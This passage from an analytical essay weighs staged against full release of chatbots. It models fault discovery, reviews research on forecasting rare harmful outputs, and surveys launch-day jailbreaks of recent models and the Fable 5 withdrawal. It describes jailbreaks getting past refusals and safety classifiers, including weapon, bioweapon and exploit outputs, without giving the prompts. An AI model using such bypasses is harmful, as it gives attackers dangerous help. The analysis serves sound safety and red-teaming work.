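| Common, full release | 1.4 minutes | 100 | 300,000 | 300,100 |
| Common, 1% stage | 2.4 hours | 100 | 3,000 | 3,100 |

A full release is hard to defend for the common fault, because it brings recognition a little over two hours sooner and causes 297,000 more occurrences. For the rare fault, it brings recognition 99 days sooner and causes 297 more occurrences. A developer might reasonably accept those extra occurrences if each were a silly answer, but not if each were an injury.

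The ratio of occurrences during repair to occurrences before recognition equals the ratio of repair time to recognition time. At full release, the rare fault takes one day to recognise and three to repair, so three-quarters of its occurrences come after somebody knows about it. If the developer could repair it instantly, a full release would lead to faster recognition than a staged release and cause no more occurrences.

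### How long a stage has to last

The 100-day wait assumes that the developer holds the product at 1% until somebody recognises the fault, which few developers would do. A two-week stage at 1% has an 87% chance of missing the rare fault, because the expected number of recognitions in that time is 0.14. If the stage misses the fault, people discover it after the developer releases the product to everyone. Averaged over both outcomes, the stage reduces the rare fault's expected occurrences from 400 to about 361, a small reduction for a two-week delay. The same stage would almost certainly reveal the common fault within a day or two.

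Two weeks at 1% produce 14 million interactions, but with *d* at 0.01 they are equivalent to only 140,000 carefully watched ones. If nobody recognises a fault in that time, the developer can use the rule of three to say with 95% confidence that its rate is below 3/140,000, or about one in 47,000. A fault at that rate would still occur about 2,100 times a day at full release. Counting all 14 million interactions as clean would make the limit a hundred times too low.

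Widening the release in steps works better than a single small stage. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (2021) reports that LinkedIn limits its internal experiments to steps of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users. If a developer spent a week on each step and stopped widening the release as soon as somebody recognised the rare fault, the model gives an average wait of 17 days and about 143 occurrences. The developer would avoid most of the extra harm of a full release without waiting 100 days. However, a product with no faults would take five weeks to reach everyone.

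Apple's App Store offers developers a much shorter phased release, over seven days, according to *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023), which treats the size of each step as a balance between controlling risk and finishing quickly. A fixed week is long enough to find common faults but not every rare one, because the time needed grows in proportion to the fault's rarity.

A staged release finds faults faster than continued internal testing, but more slowly than a full release. The table is therefore consistent with *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which gives faster discovery of defects as one purpose of a staged release.

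The developer can also raise *d*, the chance that an occurrence leads to recognition. Making *d* ten times as high shortens the wait as much as exposing ten times as many people. It also reduces the number of occurrences before recognition, while exposing more people increases the number during the repair. If reviewers read enough conversations in the 1% stage to raise *d* to 0.1, they would recognise the rare fault in 10 days on average, after 10 occurrences, and three more would follow during the repair. Reviewing at this rate costs less in a small group than across 100 million interactions a day. It also depends on reviewers being able to recognise the fault. With GPT-4o, *d* was low because a flattering reply looks like a good one.

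### Hostile users, publicity and severity

The model treats interactions as independent and interchangeable, but the behaviour of people using a newly launched chatbot is often correlated, adaptive and adversarial. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies query volume by failure probability to estimate failures at scale, and calls the result a first-order approximation that does not represent these three kinds of behaviour.

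The early group may lack the people who bring out the fault. If only hostile users trigger it and the developer invites 10,000 loyal customers, *p* is zero for that stage, and waiting longer will not reveal the fault. Choosing the 1% at random from the whole public largely avoids this, because the sample will include hostile regular users in proportion to their numbers. Random selection would still miss people who come only for the launch, as 4chan's users did for Tay, so the developer would still need instructed testers.

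Publicity can raise *d*. Suppose it makes each occurrence five times as likely to lead to recognition at full release, so *d* is 0.05 there and still 0.01 in the stage. The rare fault then causes 320 occurrences at full release, about three times the stage's 103. If the developer can also repair it in six hours instead of three days, the totals fall to 45 at full release and 100 in the stage. A full release can therefore harm fewer people than a stage, provided the fault is rare, the public is much better at noticing it and the repair is quick. Even under these assumptions, the common fault causes about 25,000 occurrences at full release and 350 in the stage.

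But publicity also changes *p*. If users copy a trigger once they hear of it, as they did with the question about eating rocks, the fault occurs more often while the developer is repairing it, and a full release does worse than the table shows.

Severity matters more than any of these adjustments. Each occurrence counts as one in the model, whether it is a wrong date that the user ignores or advice that puts someone in hospital. Comparing releases by harm requires multiplying the total number of occurrences by the average harm per occurrence. If a fault is serious enough, even the 100 occurrences before recognition are too many. That number does not depend on the share of users exposed, and only a higher *d* or better testing before release would reduce it.

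Grave harm is sometimes noticed sooner because people are more likely to complain about an injury than about a wrong date. Misuse is an exception, since somebody who has just obtained instructions for a weapon has no reason to report it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if an event too rare to show up in any sample can do unlimited harm, no method based on sampling can set an upper bound on the expected damage, however many sessions pass without a fault.

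### Why each new fault costs more than the last

A real system has many faults, and a developer wants to know how many more a larger crowd would find. The best measurements come from fuzzing, in which a program feeds vast numbers of random or randomly altered inputs to another program to make it crash. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used more than four years of processor time to run two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs. They then estimated the effect of adding machines by speeding up the recorded runs, assuming that twice as many machines would try twice as many inputs per minute.

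More machines found the same bugs proportionally faster. In a set of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would need less than a minute to expose what one machine exposed in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But in a fixed time, exponentially more machines found only linearly more new bugs. In an example from Böhme and Falk, a company that has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines moves to 2.5 million and finds five more. Once the company has fixed those, an attacker would need 250 million machines to find at most another five in the same time.

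Both results follow from how the chance of discovery depends on the number of inputs. A fault with rate *p* has a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of appearing within *n* inputs. This chance stays near zero while *n* is far below 1/*p*, climbs as *n* approaches 1/*p*, and is close to one soon afterwards. Doubling the inputs per day therefore halves the wait for a single fault, as in the exposure model. If there are many faults, each half as common as the one before, each doubling of *n* makes roughly one more of them likely to appear. Böhme and Falk point out that finding more faults does not take exponentially more inputs if only one fault remains or if all are equally common, but their measurements fit a distribution with a few very common faults and many rare ones.

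So 100 times as many users do not find 100 times as many faults. Going from 1% of users to everyone doubles the number of users between six and seven times. If each fault were half as common as the last, users would find six or seven more faults in two weeks of full release than in two weeks at 1%. These would be rarer, but not necessarily milder.

This applies only partly to people, because users, unlike identical fuzzing machines, have different questions and habits. Users also talk to each other. In a preliminary experiment, Böhme and Falk ran 32 fuzzers that could build on inputs that had reached new code. The fuzzers did little better than 32 without that ability when they did not share their discoveries, but sharing helped enormously. A public crowd that shares tricks on social media may therefore find more than the same number of people working alone, although a developer could give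 a group of testers a shared channel too. Security researchers who read the results replied that a better fuzzer can reduce the resources needed to find a new bug by orders of magnitude, which is also a reason to choose testers carefully before adding more.

Results from human bug hunters are more optimistic. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report faults, on the website HackerOne. The number of bugs found in a programme rose in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs. Yet each researcher could expect to find only a limited number in any one programme. According to the fitted curve, a second find in the same programme was little more than a quarter as frequent as a first.

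Maillart and colleagues explain this by differences between people. Each researcher has particular skills and ways of thinking, finds the bugs that those are good for, and then runs out, while other researchers find different bugs. Maillart and colleagues conclude that a programme benefits more from recruiting newcomers than from keeping its past top performers, and they criticise Uber for using its bounty programme to select a few experts to hire.

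The exact exponent of 1.10 is less convincing than the benefit of variety. It comes from comparing different programmes, and no one tested the effect of adding researchers to a programme. A large company with a lot of software and generous rewards will attract more researchers and also have more bugs to find. The data also came from rewards, so people who searched and found nothing were probably not counted, which would make the numbers of bugs and researchers rise together almost automatically.

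In the same data, discoveries usually peaked within weeks of a programme's launch and then declined roughly as time to the power −0.4. At that rate, the tenth week would bring about 40% as many discoveries as the first. Part of the decline came from researchers leaving for newer programmes with easier bugs, so the rate of discovery is a poor measure of how many faults remain.

Bounty hunters also differ from the public in that they search on purpose and get paid for reporting, so in the exposure model *d* is close to one for the bugs they find. Ordinary users have neither the skill nor the incentive to do the same. The study is good evidence for using a varied group of testers, but it does not show that millions of casual users would do as well as a few hundred varied researchers.

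### Forecasting a rare fault before it appears

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, looked for warning signs of a failure instead of waiting for one to occur. A language model's output is partly random, so a question it almost always declines may still get a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers measured that chance for each question in a small test set, even where no dangerous answer had appeared.

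The researchers then looked at how the highest chance of getting the bad answer grows with the number of questions in the set. They gave each question a score of −log(−log *q*), where *q* is its chance of getting the bad answer, so the score rises with *q*. Among the riskiest questions, the logarithm of the share scoring above a given value falls along a nearly straight line as that value rises. The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it to estimate the highest chance in a set many times larger.

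In the main experiments, another language model wrote questions asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast how likely the worst question among 10,000 to 90,000 was to get a harmful answer. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true chance 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The forecasts were off by a factor of about fifty on average, so those outside the factor-of-ten range must have been far off. For most of these tests, they computed the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which takes less computation than judging whole answers but misses harmful answers worded differently.

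If such forecasts were reliable, a small stage would be far more useful than the exposure model implies, because the developer could learn about a one-in-a-million fault from a few thousand interactions. But the developer has to know which behaviour to measure, so Google would have had to think of checking for advice about eating rocks before it could use the method. The small sample also has to come from the same population of questions as later use. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when that population changes or when attackers adapt to the system's answers.

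Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the second condition can fail badly. They applied the forecast to real user messages labeled toxic in a dataset, and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven language models they tried, the worst case was worse than the forecast. In another test, a model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were powerful attacks, so a sample of 44 usually contained none, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. When they drew the small sample only from the mildest kind of prompt, the squared error of the forecast more than quadrupled. A developer who previews a chatbot with friendly customers and extrapolates to the public is in roughly the same position. They propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to predict. This worked in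 their experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

A developer with an earlier product can avoid some of this by replaying real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, ran new models on past users' conversations to estimate how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur after launch. In 8 of the 11 categories where the true rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, their estimate was more accurate than assuming no change. It was more accurate in only 3 of the 9 categories where the rate changed less. The replayed conversations include attacks by real hostile users, but only attacks on the previous model.

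Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five small open models, without any jailbreak, to measure how much a single attempt at each question misses. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions. After 10,000 attempts at each question, 74% had produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

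Making ten thousand attempts per question takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, collected answers from this unsafe version, and corrected for how much less likely the original model was to produce each one. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a chance of one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so a closed model's developer can use it but outside testers cannot.

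Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the questions, 25 times each, without any attempt at trickery. For the model Phi-4, a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer as originally worded, and a 19% chance with the riskiest rewording. So *p* is an average over wordings whose chances of failure can differ by a factor of 100,000 or more, and 10,000 people who each ask once in their own words may find a fault that one tester would miss by asking the same question 10,000 times. The experiment also shows that software can supply some of this variety. But they tested single questions to models that do not reason before answering, so it is unproven that machine rewording can replace the long conversations and unexpected purposes that real users bring.

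## Jailbreaks in the first hours after launch

Outsiders have found jailbreaks faster and more regularly than any other fault. People were trading ways past ChatGPT's refusals within days of its launch in November 2022. OpenAI spent six months making GPT-4 safer, with help from more than 50 outside experts, yet researchers got past its safeguards within hours of its release in March 2023. Supporters of full release can cite this record as evidence that the public finds what invited testers miss, though experts jailbroke several recent models before the public had access to them, and most people who report jailbreaks on launch day are also specialists.

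Jailbreaks differ greatly in how much they unlock. A *narrow* jailbreak unlocks a single blocked behaviour, while a *universal* one unlocks a whole class of them, such as help with biological weapons, and an attacker can reuse it without reworking it for each request. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and many also run *safeguard classifiers*, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones. The classifiers may still block a person who gets past the model's training.

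### The record since 2024

Some of the times below are measured from launch, and others are hours of work by testers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, often before release.

| Model and release | Testing beforehand | First reported jailbreak | Who reported it | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Months of safety work | About four hours after launch | "Pliny", an anonymous jailbreaker | Unclear |
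| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | About 5,000 hours of red-teaming | Within a day of launch | At least three groups of researchers | A general statement about improving safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Unclear | "30 minutes" | Unclear | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Over a month of outside testing; 700,000 GPU-hours of automated attacks | Before launch, often within hours of work | UK AISI | Accepted; OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks |
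| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Four outside firms; at least 200,000 GPU-hours of automated attacks | Before launch | OpenAI's own testers | Accepted; OpenAI added mitigations |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | Outside testing from 26 October | No jailbreak, but missing refusals in an early version, within four days | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Accepted; OpenAI supplied a corrected version |

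GPT-5 is the best documented public case. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* reports that OpenAI had trained the model with a new safety method, and that a spokesperson said it had undergone about 5,000 hours of red-teaming. The security companies NeuralTrust and Tenable still got instructions for a Molotov cocktail from it in three and four messages. Another company, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and gave the model a safety score of 13.6%. The score rose to 57.1% when SPLX added a basic system prompt, the standing instructions that a business puts before every conversation. Testing the bare model can therefore produce a much worse result than testing it as a business would deploy it.

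The evidence for two of the other rows is thin. *The man who breaks every AI in hours* credits Pliny with extracting drug recipes and plans for a nuclear weapon from GPT-4o on the afternoon of its launch, but the weapon plans are alarming only if they are accurate. The claim about Claude Opus 4.6 comes from a secondary account, Intelligibberish's *Claude Opus 4.6 Jailbroken in 30 Minutes, Produced Bioweapon Instructions* (2026). The 30 minutes could mean half an hour after launch or half an hour of work at some later time.

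Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have had a widely reported jailbreak on launch day. Improved safeguards may be one reason. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI built such tests from attacks designed to beat earlier models, which makes those models look worse than they would in ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra also had no single launch hour, because it went first to a limited set of organisations and reached paying ChatGPT users over the following days (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*).

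Jailbreak resistance has not improved steadily either. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI saw it get worse in GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller related model, and adjusted both models' refusals for high-risk requests.

### Was the public faster than invited experts?

The two timings are hard to compare. UK AISI counts the hours its experts spend on an attack, but "within a day of launch" is calendar time, and nobody knows how many people were trying that day. If 1,000 people each spent five hours on GPT-5, they put in as much work as all of OpenAI's red-teamers had.

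UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert jailbroke the first in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations".

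That description is too general, because the figure comes from one pair of models and only from requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. Xander Davies, whose team does this work, gave more figures in a talk (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*). One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

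This unevenness also explains why company reports and social media can give such different impressions of the same model and both be accurate. A company invests in blocking a narrow set of the most dangerous requests, then correctly reports that these blocks are hard to get past. On launch day, somebody spends a few minutes getting an offensive or mildly dangerous answer on another subject and posts it.

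For several models, invited experts clearly found jailbreaks before the public did. The best evidence is the GPT-5.6 system card, the document in which OpenAI describes the model's testing. UK AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds before launch and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI changed the safeguards after each set of findings. Some of the jailbreaks were much more serious than one that produces a recipe for a petrol bomb, because they let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing programs to exploit them.

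A few months earlier, UK AISI's experts had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI gave them, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Finding it took six hours of work, and *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* adds that a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying OpenAI's fix. In an account of its wider work with UK AISI, OpenAI counted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to enforce its policies better or train its classifiers further.

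These experts had advantages that the public lacks. For GPT-5.6, UK AISI could read the conversation monitor's reasoning, see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and learn immediately whether a classifier had flagged an attempt. Ordinary attackers would probably have taken longer. A developer that wants to find faults quickly has good reason to give its testers these advantages, but can do so safely only with people it trusts, so the comparison is relevant even if a supporter of full release might call it unfair.

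SecureBio tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the biological classifiers switched off, and found that the model itself rarely declined requests for help in evading the checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Every version with the full production safeguards refused the task throughout, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). A member of the public would have seen only those refusals, and could not have known that the model rarely refused without the classifiers.

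The outsiders who jailbroke GPT-5 in a day worked for security companies and were not typical of its users. One of the companies, NeuralTrust, used a method it had introduced in late June, according to Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025). Techzine's *GPT-5 jailbroken within 24 hours* cites a report that the method also worked on Grok-4 and Google's Gemini. OpenAI could have tried it on GPT-5 before launch. The company now runs this kind of check routinely. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it repeated known jailbreaks from earlier testing and found no material regressions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

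Invited testers miss some jailbreaks. The four private firms that attacked GPT-6 Astra found none that met OpenAI's criteria, while OpenAI's own searches found some that got the model to help write exploits.

Even after OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.6, UK AISI expected further attacks to produce similar jailbreaks. Outsiders will probably keep finding some after every launch, no matter who tested the model beforehand.

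### What an attacker has to spend

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measured the difficulty of jailbreaking in dollars rather than hours. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), its researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and built a toolkit that recombined the parts automatically. They ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models under the same conditions. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, and estimated how much an attacker with the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal attack.

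With $58, researchers could find an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area they tested, and $24 was enough for cyberattacks alone. An attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 to find. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. At least some of the successful attacks used parts that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes.

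FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol seems to conflict with UK AISI's, since a few hours of a specialist's time would normally cost far less than $14,000. This could be because UK AISI had inside information and attacked versions that OpenAI was still repairing, while FAR.AI's headline figures assume an attacker who makes little effort and relies on the toolkit. FAR.AI also found that for some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. The $14,000 is best read as the cost of an unskilled search through known methods, and is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker would need.

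Launch-day reports group together models that differ widely in how hard they are to jailbreak. Pliny claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 soon after its release in June 2026, which Anthropic disputed, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. A list of models that somebody has claimed to break would include both Fable 5 and Grok 4.5, although FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak costs over 200 times as much to find for Fable 5 as for Grok 4.5.

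### Problems with timing the first jailbreak

A jailbreak on launch day carries little information because nearly everyone expects one. Suppose a weak model has a 99% chance of being jailbroken on its first day and a strong one has a 95% chance. If someone thinks a new model is equally likely to be weak or strong, a first-day jailbreak should raise their probability that it is weak from 50% to only 51%. A first day without a jailbreak would raise their probability that it is strong from 50% to 83%, but only if people reported every jailbreak they found.

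The time to the first jailbreak also depends on how many people are trying. A famous model will tend to be jailbroken sooner than an obscure one with identical defences, so a company whose products become more popular may appear to be getting worse at security.

People who report jailbreaks gain from being early. NeuralTrust and SPLX sell AI security, and journalists are most likely to write about them around a launch. Pliny has built a large following on social media. When he jailbroke OpenAI's gpt-oss models in August 2025, he published the result immediately instead of submitting it privately, which probably affected his eligibility for OpenAI's challenge, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025). The reports can still be accurate, but they arrive early and favour striking output, and testers who try for a day and fail have nothing to announce.

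Few readers can check claims of a jailbreak, because responsible researchers avoid spreading the danger by withholding the details that would show whether the model's answer was any good. UK AISI's own measurements record whether a model complied, and it similarly warns that a compliant answer may be inaccurate or of no use to a novice.

### Better measures

The easiest improvement is for testers to report how many hours or dollars it took to find a jailbreak, along with the attacker's skill and access. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, though, other people can copy it without spending that time or money, until the developer blocks it. A developer therefore needs to know both how hard its safeguards are to break and how quickly it can respond.

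A jailbreak's breadth matters because serious misuse takes many steps. In its plans for GPT-5.6, OpenAI assumes that a damaging cyberattack would need dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so it focuses more on universal jailbreaks than on narrow ones. An attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would have to do far more work, and repeated attempts could get the account banned.

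For the same reason, a jailbreak has to be reliable. If a single refusal ended the attempt, a jailbreak that works 90% of the time would get through 50 steps in a row only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). Real attackers can retry, so their success rate would be higher, but each retry gives the monitoring system another chance to detect them.

A jailbreak can also make the model less competent, so OpenAI measured how much ability remained. It ran the best universal jailbreak from its automated search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards running, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and after further repairs it succeeded on none. These figures are far more useful to a developer than the date of the first success. However, they cover only one attack, and UK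 AISI's experts found others that also appeared to leave the model's abilities intact.

The hardest thing to measure is how much a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools already available. UK AISI gives an example of such a measurement, from a study of ability rather than jailbreaks. People without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus, some with advanced AI models and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who had the models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A similar comparison for a jailbreak would show whether the answers it unlocks help an attacker more than existing tools do.

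By these measures, the Molotov cocktail instructions from GPT-5 were easy to get but narrow, and they gave an attacker almost nothing, since the recipe has been public for generations. A universal jailbreak for finding software vulnerabilities could give an attacker a great deal if no other model were as capable. But if an equally capable model has weaker safeguards, the attacker will use that one. FAR.AI therefore argues that the whole field's security depends heavily on the most weakly defended leading models, which cost less than $300 to break in FAR.AI's July test.

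## Claude Fable 5: a public release withdrawn after three days

Finding a jailbreak quickly helps only if somebody then recognises it as a fault and repairs it, which is the third premise of the argument for full release. Claude Fable 5 is a good test of that premise because people reacted to it so fast. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak within two days, and by the night of 12 June nobody could use it. But Anthropic withdrew the model because of a government order, and never agreed that the report described a serious fault. The repaired version returned on 1 July and blocked more harmless requests than the original.

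### From release to withdrawal

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for using such models in cyber defence. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers meant to block access to the dangerous abilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on this problem in the month before launch. Its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

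On launch day, Davies, UK AISI's red-team leader, wrote that his team had got malicious answers to single questions within a few hours of access. After two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes him as calling this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Since he posted this on launch day, the team must have begun the work before the release.

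Public claims of jailbreaks followed within about two days. Anthropic disputed Pliny's claim, saying that some of the outputs he had shared did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, already public information, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The security firm 0DIN tried jailbreaks it already knew from other models. Eleven worked on Fable 5 on the first day, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7, according to Hall's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (2026). Anyone with early access and the same collection of jailbreaks could have found those eleven before launch.

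The key report came from Amazon. Herrera and Nolan (2026) write in *The week that changed AI* that its researchers found a way past the new model's safeguards while stress-testing it, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, which he did the same day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

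The administration and Anthropic describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and did not explain the threat. The written order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

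If recognition came when officials heard from Amazon on Thursday, the repair lag was about a day, shorter than for GPT-4o. That seems to support the premise, but the speed owed a lot to circumstances another finder could not count on. Jassy already had a call booked with the White House, whereas an ordinary user would have taken the same finding to Anthropic, which had the report and left the model running.

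Officials also had other reasons to act. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given Mythos to more organisations than the government had approved, and officials suspected one of them of ties to China. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over military uses of its models. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, denied that earlier disputes had anything to do with the order. Even if he was right, it is hard to say whether the jailbreak alone would have led to a withdrawal.

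### How Amazon had access

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first members of Project Glasswing, which had given it access to the restricted Mythos model since April. Its cloud business, AWS, also sold Fable 5 from launch day. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers put the same requests to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus. This let them compare the guarded Fable 5 with the unguarded Mythos, which the general public could not do.

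Amazon's reasons for running the test remain unknown, according to Kahn (2026) in a Fortune article on the dispute. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Amazon's finding came from something close to commissioned testing. Sacks called the finder a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government.

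A partner found the bypass in the released product. It needed no special access, and a member of the public might eventually have found it too. But a few specialists at a company that already had the stronger model found it within two days, and they could presumably have done so just as quickly if Anthropic had first given Fable 5 only to its Glasswing partners. A supporter of full release can answer that thousands of hours of invited testing had not produced this report. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's choice of testers or its instructions to them. Earlier testers may also have noticed the same behaviour and thought it too minor to report.

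### Was it a fault?

Sacks set out the administration's case on X the day after the withdrawal. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports his claim that the jailbreak got past the barrier between a consumer product and Mythos's full cyber abilities. He said the government asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the barrier or take the model down, and Amodei declined. According to Sacks, the government then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

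Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. The company had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release and, he said, had lobbied the government to regulate it like a cyberweapon. He argued that a bypass that lets people use such a weapon can hardly be minor. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

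Anthropic said the report showed a narrow jailbreak that exposed nothing specific to Mythos. In its first statement, it said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It wrote that regulators would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at the leading companies if they recalled a model over a finding like that.

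In its fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. It said it had repeated that exercise with eight other models, and that all eight, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. An administration official, however, told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos.

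Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a co-author of the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She concluded that the researchers had asked for defensive work that security staff need from an AI model every day, and that this was not a bypass. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models are quite good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

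This support is less independent than it looks. Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report, and that her fellow signatories had not. Anthropic had picked her to review it and also ran the comparison with other models. But the government never published evidence that the bypass gave anyone Mythos-level abilities. News outlets, citing unnamed sources and no evidence, reported that the government suspected a China-linked group of using the jailbreak or gaining access to Mythos some other way. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos when they discussed the jailbreak.

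The main technical uncertainty is what else the same requests would have unlocked. According to Moussouris, the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. This is a sensible way to check whether a model finds known flaws, but if a test contains only flaws that weaker models can find, it cannot show whether Fable 5 would also have found flaws that only Mythos can. Kahn points out that an attacker could use the same process to look for vulnerabilities. Anthropic says its review found no such exposure, and it may well be right, but the comparison with eight weaker models does not establish this.

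Anthropic received the report almost at once, from a competent source, with a demonstration. It understood the report and decided that the model should stay online. This is a problem for the argument for full release, which depends on developers recognizing a fault when they see it. Recognition is easiest with something like Tay's posts. When an ability is used by both attackers and defenders, two well-informed parties can look at the same output and disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

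### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

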